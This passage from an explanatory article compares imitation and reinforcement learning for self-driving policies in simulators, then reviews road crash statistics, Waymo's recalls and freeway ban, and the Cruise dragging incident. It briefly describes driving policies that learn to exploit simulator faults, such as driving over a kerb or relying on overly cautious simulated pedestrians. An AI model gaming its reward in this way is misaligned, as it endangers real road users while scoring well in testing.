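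NAVSIM-v2, a test that uses real photographs, does include a collision score. Starting from positions that human drivers had reached, the single-path policy scored 90.2 for avoiding collisions after self-play and 96.1 after imitation. Starting from shifted positions that require a correction, self-play scored slightly higher, 80.4 to 79.0. The 64-path self-play policy scored higher than its imitation counterpart from both kinds of starting position. NAVSIM-v2 checks short planned paths rather than continuous driving, and neither test involved a real car.

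Gigapixel's pedestrians are its weakest part. They and the cyclists replayed recorded movements even during self-play, so they never reacted to cars. They are also boxes, without the posture or gaze that might show an intention to cross. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the box world leaves out debris, unusual obstacles and weather, and that the teacher can react to things the student cannot see.

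The last of these problems can teach the student the wrong behaviour. Suppose a child is hidden behind one parked van in 50. The teacher sees the child and brakes for that van, but passes the other 49 at normal speed. The student sees the same image every time. Its single-path version is trained to minimise the absolute difference from the teacher's path, and the best single path under that rule is the median, which passes every van at normal speed. A careful driver would slow down a little for all of them. The 64-path version could keep a braking path among its proposals, but it would still have to pick that path from an image that doesn't show the child.

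### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Many developers instead train a policy on recordings to interpret camera images and drive, then refine it with reinforcement learning. The refinement needs a simulated world that responds to the car, and recent systems simulate that world in different ways.

RAD (2025) trains in street scenes rebuilt with 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of soft, coloured blobs to photographs so that a computer can draw the street from new positions. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) names RAD as an example of reinforcement learning in such scenes, but trains its own system in the CARLA simulator. Because drawing rebuilt scenes takes a lot of computing power, *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws no images. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (Xiaomi Auto World Model Team, 2026) uses a learned world model, a network that generates the camera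 video that would follow from the car's movements.

| System | Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerlAD | 10 CARLA routes | 0.74 collisions per 100 m | 0.09 collisions per 100 m |
| CLEAR | 36 CARLA routes | 0% of routes succeeded | 25% of routes succeeded |
| Xiaomi | 1,000 scenes in its own world model | collisions in 1.2% of scenes | collisions in 0.4% of scenes |

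All three tests took place in simulation. Shi and colleagues do not report how often CLEAR collided in its driving tests, so the table gives its success rate instead.

CLEAR starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs a driving path. Reinforcement learning then trains a small addition that shifts the path sideways at four points and changes the target speed. The image-processing and language parts stay frozen, so the system cannot learn at this stage to detect obstacles that it did not learn to detect during imitation training. Reinforcement learning used 100 million samples from 64 copies of CARLA and took about six days. With a tenth of the samples and smaller training batches, the final score was 12.7, below the starting policy's 18.4.

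The gain on the 36 long routes is large, but it shrinks where the imitation policy was already good. On Bench2Drive's 220 short routes, the imitation policy SimLingo succeeded on 67.3%, and the version of CLEAR built on the same network succeeded on 68.2%. CLEAR did better at overtaking and giving way but worse in emergency braking scenarios (83.4% against 88.3%). Shi and colleagues also ran CLEAR on real photographs from the nuScenes recordings, though it had trained only on simulated images. On average, 0.30% of its planned paths collided with a recorded road user, about the same as for some systems trained on nuScenes itself. The system did not drive in that test, and they leave transfer to a real car to future work.

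The reward in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* includes a penalty that begins when a collision is less than three seconds away and grows until the collision is 1.5 seconds away. The policy is therefore penalized before it crashes, which should help because actual crashes are rare. The best policy without this training collided in 12 of the 1,000 scenes, and the trained one in 4. If the two were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The test also used the same kind of generated world in which the trained policy, but not the others, had practised.

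The paper does not say whether the other road users react to the car, and one of its examples suggests that they may not. In it, the policy without the extra training waits behind a stopped vehicle until it is hit from behind by another car. The policy with the extra training pulls out and passes. Most human drivers would have stopped behind a waiting car, so the car behind may have been following a fixed path. If so, the reward penalised the policy for waiting, which is often the right thing to do.

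### What the collision penalty and reactive traffic contribute

PerlAD's experiments separate two ingredients that the other systems combine. Training starts from moments in 1,000 clips that the Think2Drive policy recorded in CARLA. PerlAD's policy sees the camera images from one of these moments and plans a path, a skill it learned by imitation. It then samples 32 possible speeds for that path. For each speed, a simple program calculates where the car and the other road users would be over the next two seconds and gives the speed a score. Training makes the speeds that scored above the average of the 32 more likely.

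The penalty is 30 points for hitting a vehicle, 50 for a pedestrian and 10 for a traffic cone. Other terms penalise crossing solid lines and distance from the recorded drive, and reward progress along the path. At the policy's top speed of 12 m/s, the car needs about 18 m to stop under the same braking assumptions as before. It would cover that distance in 1.5 seconds at top speed, so the two-second horizon is long enough, though it would be too short for a motorway.

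Gao and colleagues trained versions with different parts of the reward and ran each on the same ten routes.

| Parts of the reward | Collisions per 100 m | Routes succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded drive only | 0.83 | 20% |
| The same, plus collision penalty | 0.41 | 20% |
| The same, plus penalty for crossing lines | 0.21 | 40% |
| The same, plus reward for progress | 0.09 | 40% |
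| All except distance from the recorded drive | 0.31 | 30% |

Adding the collision penalty halved the collision rate. Adding the other terms then cut the remaining rate by more than three quarters, although none of them explicitly involves other road users. Staying in lane keeps a car away from oncoming traffic. The distance term trains the policy in behaviour that the other terms leave out, such as slowing at stop signs. The reward for progress may also lower the rate simply because collisions are counted per metre driven and the reward makes the car drive further.

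The second experiment kept the whole reward and changed how the other road users moved. Log replay misrepresents the effects of braking because the other road users only repeat their recorded movements. Suppose the recorded driver passed a pedestrian without slowing, but the policy brakes to be safe. The recorded car behind keeps its old speed and hits the policy's car, so the policy loses 30 points for braking.

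Gao and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict how each road user will move, given the car's own planned movement. They tested it on 200 recorded situations in which they changed what the car did, mostly by making it brake suddenly. With this network, the simulated road users collided with the car in 70 cases, far fewer than the 147 and 166 with two less reactive alternatives, but still more than a third of the total.

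Training began with log replay and switched gradually to these reactive predictions during its final third. The collision rate fell from 0.20 per 100 m with log replay alone to 0.09 with the reactive stage, while the success rate stayed at 40%. The gains levelled off once about 30% of the training samples used reactive road users.

These differences rest on very few collisions. Bench2Drive's routes average about 150 m, so one run over ten of them covers roughly 1.5 km. At that distance, rates of 0.20 and 0.09 per 100 m correspond to about three collisions and one. A gain is plausible, since the reactive network reduces a known fault of log replay, but a test this small cannot establish its size. The effect of the collision penalty is better supported, because it is a difference between about twelve collisions and six.

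PerlAD succeeded on 57.3% of all 220 routes, compared with 16.7% for SparseDrive, the imitation system Gao and colleagues built it on. SimLingo, a strong imitation policy, did better at 67.3%, but it was trained on 3.1 million samples, compared with PerlAD's 230,000.

PerlAD also did well in a separate test where parked cars hid other road users. It scored 87.7 out of 100, and the best of the four other systems scored 67.8. Learning speeds from rewards may help here in a way that copying a teacher does not. If a policy passes 50 similar vans quickly and hits a child behind one of them, the penalty counts against passing any of them quickly. Gao and colleagues did not test a version without reinforcement learning here, so the cause remains uncertain.

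### When the simulated pedestrian is wrong

An imitation policy learns from real human driving, so simulator errors do not affect its training. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning learns whatever scores well in its simulator, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's faults, as happened with the car that learned to drive over a kerb.

The most dangerous error in simulating pedestrians is to make them too cautious. In a simplified version of PerlAD's reward, passing a pedestrian at the kerb earns up to 1 point for progress and hitting them loses 50. Driving on then has a positive expected reward as long as the pedestrian steps out less than about 2% of the time. If simulated pedestrians step out in 1% of such encounters and real ones in 5%, the policy learns to drive on. Its collision rate in the simulator will look good even though driving on is the wrong choice on real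 streets.

A network that learns from recordings how people react can make this error without anyone noticing. In recordings, a car usually keeps its speed when the pedestrian is clearly waiting and slows when the pedestrian is about to cross. The network may learn from this that pedestrians wait whenever a car keeps its speed. The policy could then make any simulated pedestrian stop by not braking. Gao and colleagues do not test for this. In their 200 cases, they measured only whether others avoided a car that braked or changed lanes abruptly.

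Simulation can also make a policy too timid. Replayed pedestrians walk into the car's path even when a real person would have stopped, so the policy may learn to wait for people who are waiting for it to pass. If simulated pedestrians are always upright and well lit, the policy may not respond to somebody crouching between parked cars. Pedestrians are also scarce in Xiaomi's driving recordings, where 97.7% of the clips show few or no people. The team added about 78,000 clips of collisions and other rare events to a collection of 12.6 million.

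Testing in the same simulator cannot reveal such errors, because the same faulty pedestrians appear in the test, but a comparison with real driving can. The Xiaomi team ran six versions of its driving policy in the generated world and on real vehicles. For both hazardous lane changes and late braking, the six ranked in the same order in the simulator as in the real tests. This agreement is better than Osiński and colleagues achieved in 2019, though six policies are few and the Xiaomi paper gives only these two measures. It reports no such comparison for encounters with pedestrians.

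## What driving on public roads shows

Apart from a few short drives with a safety driver, the results so far come mostly from simulators, model towns and car parks. Driverless cars now carry passengers through ordinary traffic, and the companies that run them must report crashes and safety defects to regulators. Those reports give a much better idea of which parts of driving remain difficult after years of work.

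### From failures per scene to failures per kilometre

Researchers usually count benchmark failures per scene, whereas road statistics are per kilometre. A policy that fails in 0.5% of simulated scenes and drives 90 m in each (nine seconds at 36 km/h) fails about once every 18 km, which is a very good score for a research benchmark. In the 2025 self-play study by Cornelisse and colleagues, an average of 0.44% of the vehicles in each nine-second test scene collided. At 36 km/h, that is about one collision every 20 km.

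Human drivers crash far less often. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco and one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States. To match the San Francisco figure, the policy that fails every 18 km would have to become nearly 1,400 times as reliable, failing in about one scene out of 276,000.

The two human figures differ partly because city streets are busier, and presumably also because many minor crashes never reach the police. The national figure is also too strict a benchmark for a single car, because a collision between two vehicles is counted as one crash even though both drivers were in it. Waymo makes this point on its safety data page, where the 2022 totals imply that the average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 490,000 km.

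### Why proof takes so long

A car that has never crashed may simply have been lucky. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to simulators. A policy that drove 10,000 scenes of 90 m without failure would show only that it fails less often than about once every 300 km.

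*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

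These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths during the test. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate that their cars are safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

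By the end of June 2026, Waymo's passenger service had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the first of these distances. Driving that far without a death would nearly have met Kalra and Paddock's condition, but Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries in its main comparison, in a category that contains about three crashes. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software, and one release in 2025 introduced a new fault.

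### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, because the 95% interval for a count of three extends only to about nine.

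Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal rules require of every company running driverless cars. The human rates come from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

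The following table shows the main types of injury crash, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
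| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles is about one every 39 million miles (62 million km). Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear, a category that includes both being hit from behind and hitting the vehicle in front.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Waymo analyses its own record, although it publishes the underlying data and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, who are easier to beat on average than sober, attentive drivers. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers alone, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The company adjusts for location but not for time of day.

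The choice of benchmark also has a large effect. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate it uses for comparison is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate in all five areas, by between 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, so the overall percentage depends on the mix of cities as well as on how well Waymo drives.

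Another objection is that averages can hide important problems. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that net failure rates miss what he calls risk hot-spots. These include negligent driving, behaviour that destroys trust, and risk transfer, in which total crashes fall but some group of people is worse off. The table shows no transfer of risk to pedestrians or cyclists as a whole, but it could not reveal an increase among, say, children getting off school buses. Crash counts also leave out a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

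### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo's most persistent trouble has been on freeways, which its human benchmark leaves out. Its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. It also reports that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

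In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a detection failure. It was also an operational failure, because the roadworks were planned in advance and the company could have kept its cars away. For the Bay Area, Waymo gives two causes without saying how much each contributed. The cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which is a planning failure.

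Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The update improved recognition, changed priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more scope to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

After the fix, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of the places was US Route 101, where three cars entered an active closure on 5 November (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo installed another update on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty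 Controlling Its Vehicles*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The company also stopped freeway trips in its other cities and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. As of 30 November it had no remedy other than staying off freeways. Nobody was hurt in these incidents and the cars hit nothing.

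The regulator also cited a Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Rivers reports that the police were driving slowly to hold back traffic and that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around them. Waymo has not published a cause. The most likely explanation is a failure of prediction: the software detected the police vehicles correctly but treated them as ordinary slow traffic and did not recognize what they were trying to do.

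### School buses, hand signals and floods

The clearest case of a failed prediction is from late 2025, when Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then set off again too early. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. A separate feature makes the cars avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way, so the car drove on.

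The feature for priority vehicles had been in the cars without causing this problem until engineers changed the predictions it relied on. Police issued 12 citations between September and November 2025, and there were no collisions. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took precedence.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). If that timing is right, the faulty release was probably not the only cause.

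Another recall that month followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This looks like a detection failure made worse by planning, because a person who briefly loses sight of an officer still remembers the last signal. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

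In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that may slow down but not stop when they detect floodwater they cannot cross, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty Waymo had come to such water on a 40 mph road, with no other road users involved. Since the cars detect the water, the fault lay in planning.

NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. They have not yet published their findings, so it is unclear which part of the system failed, if any did.

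### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The most damaging crash involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 m.

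The car had very little time to react before the first impact. The serious failure came afterwards, when the car did not detect that a person was underneath it and planned to clear the lane, which is sensible after a minor bump. An ordinary collision penalty in training would not have taught the car what to do next, because the simulated episode usually ends at the crash.

Cruise's operations also failed. The company left the dragging out of an early report to federal regulators. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator.

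### What the companies say about training

There is little public information about how these systems learn. Waymo's recall filings indicate that its software predicts what other road users intend separately from deciding which hazard or vehicle takes priority, but the filings do not include how Waymo trained either function. Waymo's researchers have published work on combining imitation with reinforcement learning, but the company's cars may not use that method.

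Wayve is the only one of these companies known to have started with reinforcement learning on an empty lane, but it now trains on very large amounts of recorded and synthetic driving. Tesla's engineers have described their system mostly in talks. They say it is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands and learns largely from video of customers' driving. They have also mentioned reinforcement learning but have not shown how much it contributes.

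*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, from the truck developer PlusAI, gives the most specific account. The company's SuperDrive system starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. PlusAI then uses self-play to simulate highway traffic, including heavy trucks, and deliberately makes that traffic harder to handle. In one example, 60% of the simulated drivers try to change lanes at the same time. SuperDrive proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.

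Plus's account is ambiguous about how SuperDrive learns. In some places self-play produces examples for SuperDrive to learn from, while in others SuperDrive itself improves by trial and error. Plus also writes that SuperDrive develops cooperative habits, such as letting another vehicle merge, without anybody programming them. That is plausible on a highway, where refusing to cooperate often leads to a crash, but the Tartu policy learned to avoid collisions at stop lines without learning who should go first. Plus gives no crash rates to support its claim that SuperDrive is becoming safer than a human driver.

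None of the four companies describes a policy that learned to follow empty roads and had obstacles added later. Wayve's early car came closest, but the company replaced that approach. The road records therefore show only what remains hard for systems that learned from traffic or were designed for it from the start, not how a policy first trained on empty roads would perform in traffic.

### Are other road users the hard part?

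The share of injury crashes that involve other road users is weak evidence of what is difficult for a self-driving car. Only two of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes involved a single vehicle, but Waymo estimates that the share is also low for human drivers, at about 7%, because crashes seldom hurt anyone unless a second road user is involved.

Waymo's safety record varies by type of crash. Compared with human drivers, it has eliminated nearly all injury crashes at intersections and about nine in ten of those with pedestrians. It has done worst with front-to-rear crashes. Some of these happen when another driver runs into a car that is braking properly, which no policy can prevent, but PlusAI points out that a policy can make them less likely by driving predictably. On this evidence, other road users are still the main source of injuries, but a well-developed system can deal with them better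 than people do.

Unusual road layouts are arguably the harder problem now. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones about 24 times between April and November 2026, after two rounds of fixes, and the company lost its access to California's freeways because of these incidents. The cars often did not recognise the closures, but better perception alone might not have been enough, because in May some cars may have entered a closed lane to avoid another hazard. If that hazard was other traffic, the problems of handling unusual layouts and handling other road users are connected.

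Traffic rules are hard to follow mainly when they depend on other people. Stopping at a red light requires only seeing the light. The school-bus failures happened when a car had to predict what a bus would do, and the hand-signal failures happened when it had to remember an instruction from somebody it could no longer see. Simulated traffic rarely includes either situation. These cases support both explanations, but they are quite different from the usual example of a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian.

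Remote support can help with situations that develop slowly. For example, a remote worker can tell a stopped car how to get around a blocked street. Freeways allow much less time, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 280 m in ten seconds. California's new rules set standards for remote staff and require driverless cars to stay out of emergency zones, or leave if they are already inside, according to Automotive Fleet.

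Cost probably limits how many companies get far enough to learn which problems are hard. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test with a human driver, down from 58, and says only Waymo has a permit to run a commercial driverless service. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and resources needed to expand the business. But cost partly results from the other difficulties, since a company has to pay for the driving, simulation and staff needed to deal with them.

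The number of failures per encounter would settle the matter. Waymo's cars meet pedestrians and other vehicles constantly, and closed freeway lanes much less often. Twenty-four wrong entries could therefore mean a far higher failure rate than seven pedestrian injuries, even though the injuries did more harm. Waymo's July recall filing on construction zones does not include the number of zones its cars handled correctly, so outsiders cannot calculate that rate from it.
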